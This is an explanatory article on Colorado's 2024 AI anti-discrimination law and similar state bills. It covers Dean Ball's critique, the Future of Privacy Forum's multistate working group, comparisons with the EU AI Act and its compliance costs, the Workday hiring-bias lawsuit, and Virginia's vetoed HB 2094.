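# Dean Ball, Industry and the Dispute over Colorado-Style State AI Bills

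## Colorado's 2024 law and the multistate group of legislators

Colorado-style AI bills are proposals in US state legislatures to prevent discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. They impose duties on the companies that build such systems and the businesses that use them, most of which apply before anyone has been harmed. Colorado enacted the first such law in May 2024. By February 2025, legislators in about a dozen other states had introduced or announced similar bills. Several of the sponsors knew each other from the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group (the Working Group), a body of state legislators and officials convened by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington non-profit. Free-market think tanks and industry groups attacked the bills as costly copies of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, while the sponsors and civil rights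 and consumer groups defended them.

Dean Ball was one of the most insistent critics. He was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and wrote the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025), he predicted that within a year or two AI would become the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history. That did not happen, and by July 2025 every comprehensive bill outside Colorado had stalled, been vetoed or shrunk drastically, according to the law firm Debevoise's survey *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What's Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025).

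### What the Colorado law required

The other states worked from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). Its central term, algorithmic discrimination, means "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that an AI system causes and that puts people at a disadvantage because of their race, sex, age, disability, religion, limited English or another protected trait. The word "impact" covers unintended harm. The word "unlawful" ties the definition to existing civil rights law, since the act has no test of its own for when an unequal result becomes illegal. A company could test its own system for bias, or use one to widen an applicant pool and increase diversity, without falling under the definition.

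The duties applied to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets any of the following, or on its cost or terms: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A substantial factor comes from an AI system, helps make the decision and can change the outcome. The legislators added that the term includes any content, prediction or recommendation about a person that someone uses as a basis for the decision.

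The act required developers (those who build or substantially modify a system) and deployers (those who use it) to use reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers were responsible only for risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses". A company that met the act's other requirements, and any rules the attorney general made, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. To win a case against it, the state would have to overcome that presumption with evidence.

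A developer had to give its customers documents on:

- the system's purpose, its foreseeable uses and the uses known to be harmful;
- the type of data behind its training, in high-level summary, and the checks for bias in that data;
- its known limitations, and how the developer had tested it for performance and discrimination;
- how people should use and monitor it.

A developer also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that a system in use had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer. These duties did not require it to reveal trade secrets.

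The law required more of deployers. They needed a risk-management program that was reasonable given their size, the sensitivity of their data and a recognized standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They had to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, discrimination risks, performance measures and safeguards, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. They also had to check in a separate annual review that the system was not discriminating.

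Deployers had to tell people about the system before using it in a decision about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, how much the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data. They could then correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

The act had many exemptions. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a risk-management program, impact assessments or a public summary if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed and passed on the developer's assessment. It still had to use reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals. The act treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms, and banks as compliant if their regulators already imposed equivalent requirements. It did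 not cover systems approved by a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration. Spreadsheets, calculators, spam filters and chat tools with a policy against discriminatory content were not considered high-risk unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Individuals could not sue under it, though they kept any claims they had under other laws. A violation was an unfair trade practice, but a company had a defense if it found and cured the problem through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, but lawmakers postponed that date and then passed a new statute, which CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes as years in the making.

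### The governor's reservations

Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor and a former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill on May 17, 2024, after it passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22. He wrote in his signing letter that he did so "with reservations", as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported the same day. His administration had wanted a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Polis wrote that the law created a "complex compliance regime" and that state-by-state regulation could dampen innovation and competition. He urged legislators and industry to revise the law before it took effect, and asked Congress for a single national approach that would preempt, or override, varying state requirements. The free-market R Street Institute's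 *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* said the letter read more like a veto notice.

Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) quotes his most specific complaint, that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this bill regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent". This oversimplifies employment law. Since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an employer can break federal law with a neutral hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, known as disparate impact, unless the practice is related to the job. Colorado's new requirement was to look for disparate impact in advance and keep records of the search.

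The attorney general's office testified that it feared the bill's guardrails were too weak. The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, conceded that the bill was not everything he had wanted and that it had originally covered a much broader range of technologies.

### A hiring example

Suppose a Denver company with 120 employees advertises a job and 400 Colorado residents apply, 200 from each of two ethnic groups. The company licenses a vendor's tool, built on a language model, that reads each résumé and ranks the applicants. A recruiter looks over the ranking and shortlists 96 people for a first interview, 60 from one group (30%) and 36 from the other (18%).

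Hiring counts as a consequential decision, but the recruiter made this one, so coverage depends on whether the ranking was a substantial factor. In Colorado it was, because the ranking assisted the recruiter, could have changed who got an interview, and came from an AI system. The exemption for chat tools does not apply when the tool is a substantial factor. If the model had only converted the résumés to a common format and the recruiter had read and ranked them herself, the company could have claimed a separate exemption for narrow procedural tasks and had almost no obligations.

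Other definitions would change the answer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a slide deck for state officials, places "substantial factor" midway between a strict test, under which the AI must be the controlling factor, and a loose one, under which it need only facilitate the decision. Under the strict test, a recruiter's quick look at the ranking might exempt the company from every duty. Ball noted that advocates complained of this problem with New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools. Colorado's definition is closer to the loose test than the word "substantial" suggests, because a factor need only assist in the decision and be capable of altering it.

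Ball argued that nobody knew what the bills covered. He gave a similar example, an employer filtering résumés with ChatGPT, and answered "Maybe!" to whether it counted. Colorado's statute gives a firmer answer. His other example, a social media platform whose algorithm shows a job advertisement mainly to young men, is harder. The algorithm affects who hears of the vacancy, but the employer never uses its output to judge a particular applicant. A state task force set up to improve the law reported in January 2025 that its members were in "firm disagreement" over how to define a substantial factor.

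In the Denver case, the vendor must give the company the documents on training data, limitations and bias testing. The company must have a risk-management program, an impact assessment and an annual review. It must notify all 400 applicants before it decides, and then give the 304 who miss the shortlist its reasons, a chance to correct their data and a way to appeal. If it had 30 employees instead of 120 and met the other conditions, it could drop the program and the assessments, but it would still have to write to those 304 people. If it had skipped the vendor and pasted the résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, it would probably have carried more of the burden, because ranking applicants may lie outside the uses the chatbot's maker intended and contracted for.

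Dividing 18% by 30% gives a selection ratio of 0.6. The act sets no numerical limit, but under federal guidelines from 1978 on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 was a rough sign of adverse impact. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the gap. If both groups had the same 24% chance of making the shortlist, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 4.3 percentage points. The actual gap of 12 points is 2.8 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one in 200 such rounds of hiring. With 50 applicants in each group and shortlists of 15 and 9, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in six.

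This could happen without anyone at the company or the vendor intending it or knowing which group an applicant belonged to. The model might give higher scores for unbroken careers or certain universities, which might be more common in the first group. The ratio does not prove a violation, since the company may be able to show that the traits the model scores highly are related to the job. But a company that had used reasonable care would look into it. If it found that the tool had caused unlawful discrimination, it would have 90 days to notify the attorney general. If the company sent the vendor a credible report, the vendor would then have its own 90 days to warn the attorney general and its other customers.

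### The Working Group

Rodriguez and James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, wrote identical bills as a framework that other states or Congress could adopt, The Sum & Substance reported. Maroney's came first, in February 2024, and became the model for Colorado's law. As Colorado neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto his state's version. That bill failed, but Rodriguez went ahead with his.

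By then Maroney was already leading a much larger effort. He had first spoken of a multistate group in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The members date their cooperation to 2022. Maroney said the states' separate privacy laws had taught them that the technology industry disliked a patchwork, and he hoped early cooperation would produce common definitions. Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023) described about 90 legislators and staff from roughly 30 states meeting every two weeks through FPF to write a shared bill template. Maroney told Axios that he hoped for "some good model legislation". Parts of the framework are older than the group, since a California bill from January 2023 already combined consequential decisions, annual impact assessments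 and a ban on algorithmic discrimination.

In October 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that the Working Group had grown to more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. Maroney chaired its steering committee, which had ten legislators (seven Democrats and three Republicans) and one official from California's privacy agency. The Working Group alternated between sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and staff.

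On December 12, 2024, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, published *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* on its website, an open letter that 62 legislators from 32 states had signed. They called for strong privacy laws as the basis of AI policy, a right to know when AI makes a consequential decision about one's life, and human oversight of important systems. They also promised to release draft model legislation by early January and collect comments on it, and said no member was bound to endorse another's draft. The Working Group heard from industry on January 27, when Bethany Abbate testified for the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include AI developers (*Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, 2025).

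In February 2025 Ball listed the states that were considering laws substantially similar to Colorado's. The table sets his list beside the steering committee.

| State | Bill in 2025 | Steering-committee member from the state |
|---|---|---|
| California | Bill expected; agency rules | Maureen Mahoney (privacy agency) |
| Connecticut | SB 2 | James Maroney (D), chair |
| Illinois | SB 2203 | None |
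| Iowa | No number yet | None |
| Maryland | SB 936 | Katie Fry Hester (D) |
| Massachusetts | HD 4053, HD 396 | None |
| Nebraska | LB 642 | None |
| New Mexico | HB 60 | None |
| New York | AB 768, SB 1962 | Kristen Gonzalez (D) |
| Oklahoma | HB 1916 | None |
| Texas | HB 1709 | Giovanni Capriglione (R) |
| Virginia | HB 2094 | Michelle Maldonado (D) |

### The charge against the Future of Privacy Forum

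Ball argued that so many similar bills could not have appeared by chance, and he named FPF and its Working Group as the proximate cause. He wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill, and that the bills shared mechanisms and often identical language. FPF staff had published broadly supportive op-eds, and legislators had publicly thanked them for their efforts. Ball granted that it was impossible to say who had led the work, but he found it hard to believe that FPF had been an entirely neutral facilitator. He thought its role was, in many ways, to bring European technology regulation to American statehouses.

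He also pointed out that nearly all of the largest technology companies funded FPF, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and many Fortune 500 firms, but said he was not asserting that any of them supported the bills. The funding could as easily suggest that FPF is friendly to industry. FPF says it has more than 220 member companies and gets over 90% of its money from private sources.

Ball's list does not fully support his claim about the steering committee. Five of the ten legislators came from states on the list, and a sixth, Rodriguez, had sponsored the Colorado law. The other four came from Alaska, Florida and Minnesota, which are not on the list, though Ball may have had earlier or narrower bills in mind. The bills do share wording, but Maroney and Rodriguez had deliberately written identical bills, and sponsors elsewhere could copy a published statute without FPF's help.

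In January, before Ball's essay appeared, FPF's chief executive, Polonetsky (2025), wrote in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* that several lawmakers had asked FPF in 2023 to act as an independent facilitator, and that it neither drafted bills nor pressed lawmakers toward any particular approach. According to the group's web page, Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, the group did not aim to advance specific proposals, although members might publish model bills on their own initiative. That is hard to reconcile with the template Maroney described in 2023, or with the models that the letter's signatories promised together. FPF's staff also did more than book speakers. In a report on the bills of 2023 and 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". The legislators were therefore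 coordinating openly, with FPF closely involved, but nothing in this record shows that FPF wrote a bill.

On February 25, 2025, twelve days after Ball's essay, Jules Polonetsky answered the critics on the Future of Privacy Forum's website. He wrote that FPF did not work to import European-style regulation, and that it agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not suit the United States. He said lawmakers set the Working Group's agenda, and FPF had played no part in the Texas bill and had no position on it. Capriglione, he said, had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. Polonetsky also announced that FPF was withdrawing from the Working Group so that misperceptions about the group would not damage FPF's non-partisan reputation.

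Polonetsky also rejected a claim about government money from an unnamed "recent op-ed". The most likely source is a piece that Fox News published that month, which put federal commitments to FPF at nearly $5 million over three fiscal years and accused FPF of drafting state bills to preserve President Biden's AI policy. He may instead have meant an earlier UnHerd article, from January 24, which listed grants from the State Department and the National Science Foundation and linked FPF to Capriglione's bill. Polonetsky replied that the grants paid for work on cross-border data flows and privacy-enhancing technologies, and that FPF had neither sought nor received grants for its state work.

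This did not satisfy Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. In April he accused FPF of using federal grants to advocate for state AI laws, in a committee press release titled *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Sen Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he also called FPF a key player in creating the Texas bill, a role FPF had already denied. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025) cited a 2024 announcement in which FPF presented two federal grants as advancing Biden's executive order on AI. The announcement ties the grants to Biden's AI policy but is not evidence that they paid for the Working Group.

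Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) later took up a similar role. It hosts a State AI Policy Forum for legislators and their staff, with a steering committee of state legislators. Princeton CITP's *The State AI Policy Forum* says the forum focuses on understanding rather than advocacy. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* calls it a new group, so it looks more like a separate effort than the old group moved to Princeton.

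## The arguments over European influence, cost and need

Legislators had to judge the bills by what they would do, whoever had organized them. Ball argued that the bills imported major parts of the EU AI Act, that complying with them would cost too much, and that existing law already dealt with the problem. The bills did borrow from the European law but left out its most demanding parts, and Ball's main cost figure rests on a misreading.

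### What the bills took from Europe

Ball printed passages of the EU AI Act beside passages of Virginia's HB 2094. Both texts attach duties to particular high-risk uses of AI, and the overlapping uses include employment, education and financial services. Both require developers to pass on the information their customers need to comply. Ball also pointed out that after the EU adopted its privacy regulation, the GDPR, in 2016, several states passed their own privacy laws, and a profession grew up to write the assessments those laws required. In his account, many of the same academics, activists, legislators, lobbyists and consultants expected the states to follow Europe on AI too. This is the "Brussels effect", in which strict European rules become the standard elsewhere.

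His best evidence is the list of systems that do not count as high-risk.

| The EU AI Act exempts a system intended to | Virginia's HB 2094 exempts a system intended to |
|---|---|
| perform a narrow procedural task | perform a narrow procedural task |
| improve the result of a completed human activity | improve the result of a completed human activity |
| detect patterns in decisions, or departures from them, if it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review | detect patterns in decisions, or departures from them, with no condition about human review |
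| prepare for an assessment in one of the Act's listed high-risk uses | prepare for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision |

The two lists are too similar to be a coincidence. In *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the two texts and agrees that they are closest here. Caroli also thought the drafters had copied the EU's rule on labeling AI-generated content, including its treatment of artistic works.

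But the clearest copying made Virginia's bill lighter, because exemptions take systems out of a law. The European version has more conditions. A provider (the EU's word for a developer) that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system, and it cannot claim one for a system that profiles people. Even so, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst regard the exemptions as a potential loophole, because they encourage companies to add a human to the process, sometimes only for show. Virginia dropped the condition about human review. Colorado's law has only two of the four exemptions.

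The impact assessments have less in common. Both require a deployer to state what the system is for, what harm it might do and how people will oversee it. The EU's also covers how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it will affect, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. Virginia's covers only one kind of harm, algorithmic discrimination, but it also requires the deployer to state whether it has kept to the uses the developer intended. The EU requires the assessment from only some deployers. Ball wrote that European deployers must also have a risk-management plan, but according to Kaminski and Selbst, providers have that duty, and deployers mainly have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system.

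Compulsory impact assessments are not a purely European idea either. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues noted in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that New Jersey already had a proposal to require them for high-risk AI. They finished the study in April 2021, the month the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Other shared terms also have mixed origins. The definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which first approved it in 2019 with the first Trump administration's support. "Consequential decision" resembles a phrase in the GDPR that European negotiators considered for the AI Act but left out.

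The state bills may have been broader than the EU's law in one respect. Colorado and Virginia omitted the part of the OECD definition about AI systems varying in autonomy and adaptiveness. CSIS warns that, because of this omission, the bills could cover decades-old software that the EU Act might exclude.

The states left out the core of the European law, which Kaminski and Selbst trace to the EU's safety rules for products such as toys and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, in some cases with an outside body. The provider must show that the system meets requirements on training data, documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and that the company has a quality management system and a plan to monitor the product after sale. National authorities can inspect the company and withdraw the product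 from the market. The Act also bans some practices, such as social scoring and inferring workers' emotions. European legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT.

Virginia's bill concentrated on high-risk systems, though it also defined general-purpose models. Its central duty was to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and it had no product checks or bans. CSIS counts nine requirements and ten obligations for a European provider, against two obligations for a Virginia developer. The gap for deployers is much smaller, with four obligations in Europe and three in Virginia. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules reach €15 million in the EU, while Virginia's maximum was $10,000 per violation.

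The first Texas bill, HB 1709, fits Ball's description better. It copied several of the European bans, including those on social scoring and subliminal manipulation. *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) reports that it required developers to keep detailed records of their training data, where the EU asks for summaries, and set fines of up to $200,000 per violation. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, largely supported the bill and called it "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the EU Act. That is fair to the bill as a whole, since Texas did not propose to certify AI products before sale, but the training-data requirement was stricter than the EU's.

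Ball also argued that the states went further than Europe on liability. Almost all the bills exposed developers to negligence claims, while the EU had just backed away from its own plan for AI liability. He expected many lawsuits, especially in Virginia and New Mexico, where he said individuals could sue. However, the Virginia bill that reached the governor left enforcement to the attorney general.

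### What compliance would cost

Because the bills resembled the AI Act, Ball used an estimate of the Act's cost as a rough guide to theirs. He wrote that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had found that the Act could add as much as 17% to any company's spending on AI, though 5–15% was more typical. He thought that even at the low end, the bills would be among the most significant American technology laws of his lifetime.

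The 17% comes from the study by Renda and colleagues, which CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the European Commission. They imagined an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, or $200,000 at the time, and priced five requirements:

- training data: €2,763
- documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- information for users: €3,627
- human oversight: €7,764
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733

The total is €29,277 a year, or 17.22% of the development cost, for a high-risk system at a company that was doing none of these things already. Renda and colleagues expected existing good practice and experience to bring it down to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025.

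The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, applied the 17% to all AI spending before Ball did. It concluded in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's correction, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), explained that the main costs applied only to high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10% of the total. It also gave the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Ball probably mistook that share for a cost when he wrote "5-15% of overall AI spending."

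The difference is large. For a firm that spends $200,000 on AI, the study implies these annual costs:

| How the firm spends the $200,000 | If it meets none of the requirements already (17.22%) | If it follows common good practice (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| All on one high-risk system | $34,400 | $22,000 |
| 10% on high-risk systems, the rest on other AI | $3,400 | $2,200 |

On Ball's reading, every firm would pay about $34,000. On the study's assumptions, the average firm would pay a tenth of that or less. But few firms are average, and an employer whose only AI is a tool for ranking job applicants belongs in the top row, as does the vendor that built it. The 10% assumption is also open to dispute. Axel Voss, then a member of the European Parliament, asked for a new assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022), partly because he thought the Act's definition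 of high-risk was too broad for the share to be so low.

There are other reasons to think the study's figures were too low for Europe. Renda and colleagues left out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants. They valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts at their own workshop considered too low for AI specialists. Certification would add another €16,800–23,000 per system, or roughly $20,000–27,000 for the $200,000 system. Setting up a quality management system from scratch and bringing one product to market could cost a company €193,000–330,000, and then €71,400 a year. Ball himself noted that the study came before ChatGPT. It estimated costs for systems with one purpose, whereas a company may use a language model for hundreds.

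Much of this does not apply to an American state. The bills did not require certification. Most of the cost of robustness and accuracy, the most expensive of the five items, would also not apply, because developers had to describe how they had tested a system but did not have to meet a standard of accuracy or security. The bills do have close equivalents to the items for documents and user information, which together cost €8,017, or about $9,400, for the $200,000 system.

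The state bills would also have created costs that the European study did not estimate. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of making one system comply, and assumed that developers, deployers and end users would end up sharing it. Under a Colorado-style bill, the employer in the Denver hiring example would have to pay for its own paperwork, 304 explanations and any appeals. A vendor with 1,000 mid-sized customers might give them all the same documents, but each customer would still need its own assessment.

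Ball had described this burden in more detail in January, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* (2025). Deployers in Texas would have had to assess every use of a system and update the paperwork whenever someone substantially modified the model. He wrote that this happens almost monthly with leading language models, so companies would be constantly rewriting their documents. This is exaggerated, because the Texas bill required an assessment every year and another within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification", and Virginia's definition of that term covered only deliberate changes that created a new risk of discrimination. Most monthly updates would probably not qualify, though companies would still have to check.

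Ball's complaint about paperwork is therefore stronger than his figure. Even CSIS, which thought the comparison with Europe badly misleading, wanted simpler rules for deployers. It gave the example of a public school trying to apply a highly technical fifty-page international standard.

### Whether existing law is enough

Discrimination in hiring, lending and housing was illegal long before these bills, whether a person or a program was responsible. Ball argued that companies discover many biased systems in testing, and that the authorities can deal with the rest under civil rights and consumer protection law. The bills went further by trying to prevent discrimination in advance, but he thought the benefits were too modest to justify this. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include Alphabet and Microsoft, similarly told Meyer that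 federal and state discrimination laws already applied to AI, so the Texas bill would add "a third layer of regulation".

Ball gave two examples of the harm. *The Washington Post* had surveyed police departments and found eight false arrests caused by flawed facial recognition, among thousands of arrests. Prosecutors dropped the charges in all eight cases. Ball knew of no study that compared this error rate with that of police without the software, and he guessed that the software did better. The second example was an algorithm that hospitals used to recommend care. Its developers had trained it on past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it recommended less care for them. Ball called this a poorly designed system but doubted that it justified "the imposition of the AI Act on the American economy".

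The arrests are weak evidence for either side. Colorado's law did not cover them, since an arrest is not one of its consequential decisions. Wrongful arrests are also unusually easy to discover, because the person arrested knows about the mistake and usually has a lawyer. The hospital algorithm is a better test, and it counts against Ball. A patient who received less care had no reason to complain, because she had no way of knowing that a program had underestimated her needs. The program used spending to measure need, which is the kind of flaw that a developer's documents and a deployer's assessment should reveal.

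Ball also used only the European study's findings on cost. Renda and colleagues reviewed the evidence of harm too, and described bias and discrimination as perhaps the most widely documented risk that AI poses to fundamental rights. They collected documented cases but did not estimate how often such harm occurs. Answering Ball's question about whether the benefits justify the cost also requires that estimate.

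Civil rights, consumer and labor groups answered that the right to sue is of little use to people who do not know that an algorithm shaped a decision about them, so they valued the notices and explanations in the bills. They worried most that companies would avoid these duties. The first draft of the Texas bill covered any system that was a "contributing factor" in a decision, but the version Representative Capriglione introduced covered only systems that were a "substantial factor". Scherer told Meyer that companies could then escape the law by having an employee "rubber-stamp" the algorithm's recommendations.

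He said that this had already happened in New York City. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021, requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and to tell candidates about them. But it applies only where a tool replaces human judgment or largely determines the result. An employer can decide that its recruiters make the real choice, and then publish no audit and send no notice. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the recruiters do make that choice. Wider definitions, though, are open to Ball's complaint that businesses could not tell whether the law covered them. Both objections are sound, because a narrow definition encourages token human review and a wide one covers a manager who asks a chatbot to summarize résumés.

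### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is the fullest test so far of whether existing law can address algorithmic discrimination. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organizations. In 2023 a job applicant, Derek Mobley, sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him in violation of federal employment, age and disability laws.

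Workday replied that it was not his employer. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the companies that used its software, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. This supports Ball and Omaar's argument, because it means federal law from before the AI era can apply to a software vendor as well as an employer. On May 16, 2025, the court also gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim.

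Federal support for such cases was weakening by then. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had earlier backed Mobley, citing its guidance on bias in hiring software, but that guidance later disappeared. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs could still rely on disparate impact, but in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring such claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held the same. The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the largest American group for older people, asked the judge to reject Workday's argument, as Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports.

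In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case, Rita Lin, let claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law go forward, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs wanted to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

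On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse the new classes and break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday said it made none of the hiring decisions and that the classes could include millions of people who had applied to hundreds of employers over six years. The lawsuit challenges three features. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them. To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did.

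So existing law does apply, but more than three years of litigation have not settled whether the tools discriminate, or even which applicants they assessed. A notice like the one Colorado's law required would have helped identify those applicants, because each employer would have told them about the system before using it. But it would not have settled whether the tools discriminate. Colorado banned only "unlawful" discrimination and gave individuals no new right to sue, so applicants would still have needed the older laws, including whatever remained of disparate impact. Ball objected that the bills would bring more lawsuits, but his alternative of using existing law also relies on lawsuits, and this one could involve millions of people.

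## The bills in Virginia, Texas, Connecticut and other states

In 2025 only Virginia's legislature sent its governor a bill close to Colorado's, and he vetoed it. Texas enacted a much weaker law than its sponsor had first proposed. Connecticut's bill failed for a second year, and in 2026 the state settled for a disclosure rule on employment decisions.

### Virginia

Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate and member of the Working Group's steering committee, introduced HB 2094 in January 2025. The House passed it by 51 to 47 on February 4, and the Senate passed an amended version by 21 to 19 on February 19. The House accepted the Senate's changes the next day by 52 to 46, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmakers Pass AI Discrimination Law* reports that the votes followed party lines.

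The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) had the same main parts as Colorado's law: reasonable care, documents from developers, and risk programs, impact assessments and notices from deployers. But it covered far fewer systems, because an AI system was a substantial factor only if its output was the "principal basis" for a decision, meaning the decision was made without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or without "meaningful consideration by a human".

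The "or" can be read in two ways. If any human involvement exempted a system from the bill, the recruiter in the Denver hiring example would have freed her employer from every duty by looking over the ranking. Advocates complained of this loophole in New York City. If the human also had to consider the output meaningfully, a quick look would not have been enough.

The bill was narrower than Colorado's law in other ways too:

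- It covered decisions about whether a person got a loan, a home or insurance, but not decisions about the price or terms.
- It excluded 19 technologies outright, including databases, spreadsheets and chatbots with a policy against discriminatory content. Colorado excluded such tools only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision.
- A deployer had to give reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal only if it had used personal data that the person had not supplied. An employer whose tool read nothing but the applicants' own résumés would have owed the rejected ones none of these.
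- Government bodies could not be deployers. The bill listed parole as a consequential decision, but a parole board that used a risk score would have had no duties. A public school, the example CSIS gave of an overburdened deployer, would also have been outside the bill.

The bill was unclear about which workers it covered. It treated decisions about access to employment as consequential, but it protected "consumers", a term that excluded anyone acting in an employment context. Job applicants were probably still covered, since otherwise the mention of employment would have had no effect. Employees seeking promotion had a weaker claim to coverage.

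Maldonado's original text was stricter. It required distributors to withdraw or recall a system that broke the rules, a duty much like one in the EU AI Act. It also exempted banks only if their regulators imposed requirements at least as strict. The final version placed no duties on distributors and exempted a bank if its regulator had published any guidance that applied to high-risk AI.

Virginia's bill required more of businesses than Colorado's law in two ways. It had no exemption for small firms, as the law firm Davis Polk pointed out. It also required a new impact assessment before a deployer used any "significant update" to make decisions, without defining that term. Ball's concern about having to rewrite documents whenever a language model changes therefore applied more strongly to Virginia's bill than to the Texas bill, about which he first raised it.

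However, Ball was wrong that individuals could sue under the Virginia bill. Both the January text, which predates his essay, and the final text ruled out private suits. The $10,000 maximum penalty applied only to willful violations. The maximum for other violations was $1,000, and the attorney general could first give a company 45 days to fix the problem.

### The veto

Business groups began asking Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, for a veto as soon as the Senate voted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to him on February 19 that lawmakers should rely on existing laws and add new rules only where those fell short. Pluribus News' *AI regulation advocates steer around more potholes* (2025) reports that Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told him Virginia should not add barriers while the Trump administration was removing them. In *Letter to Virginia Governor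 Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, Thierer and Melvin made R Street's case against the bill, including Ball's point that the EU had just dropped its own AI liability plan.

Privacy advocates, by contrast, thought the bill was too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had testified against it, and EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) argued that companies could decide for themselves that the bill didn't cover their use of AI.

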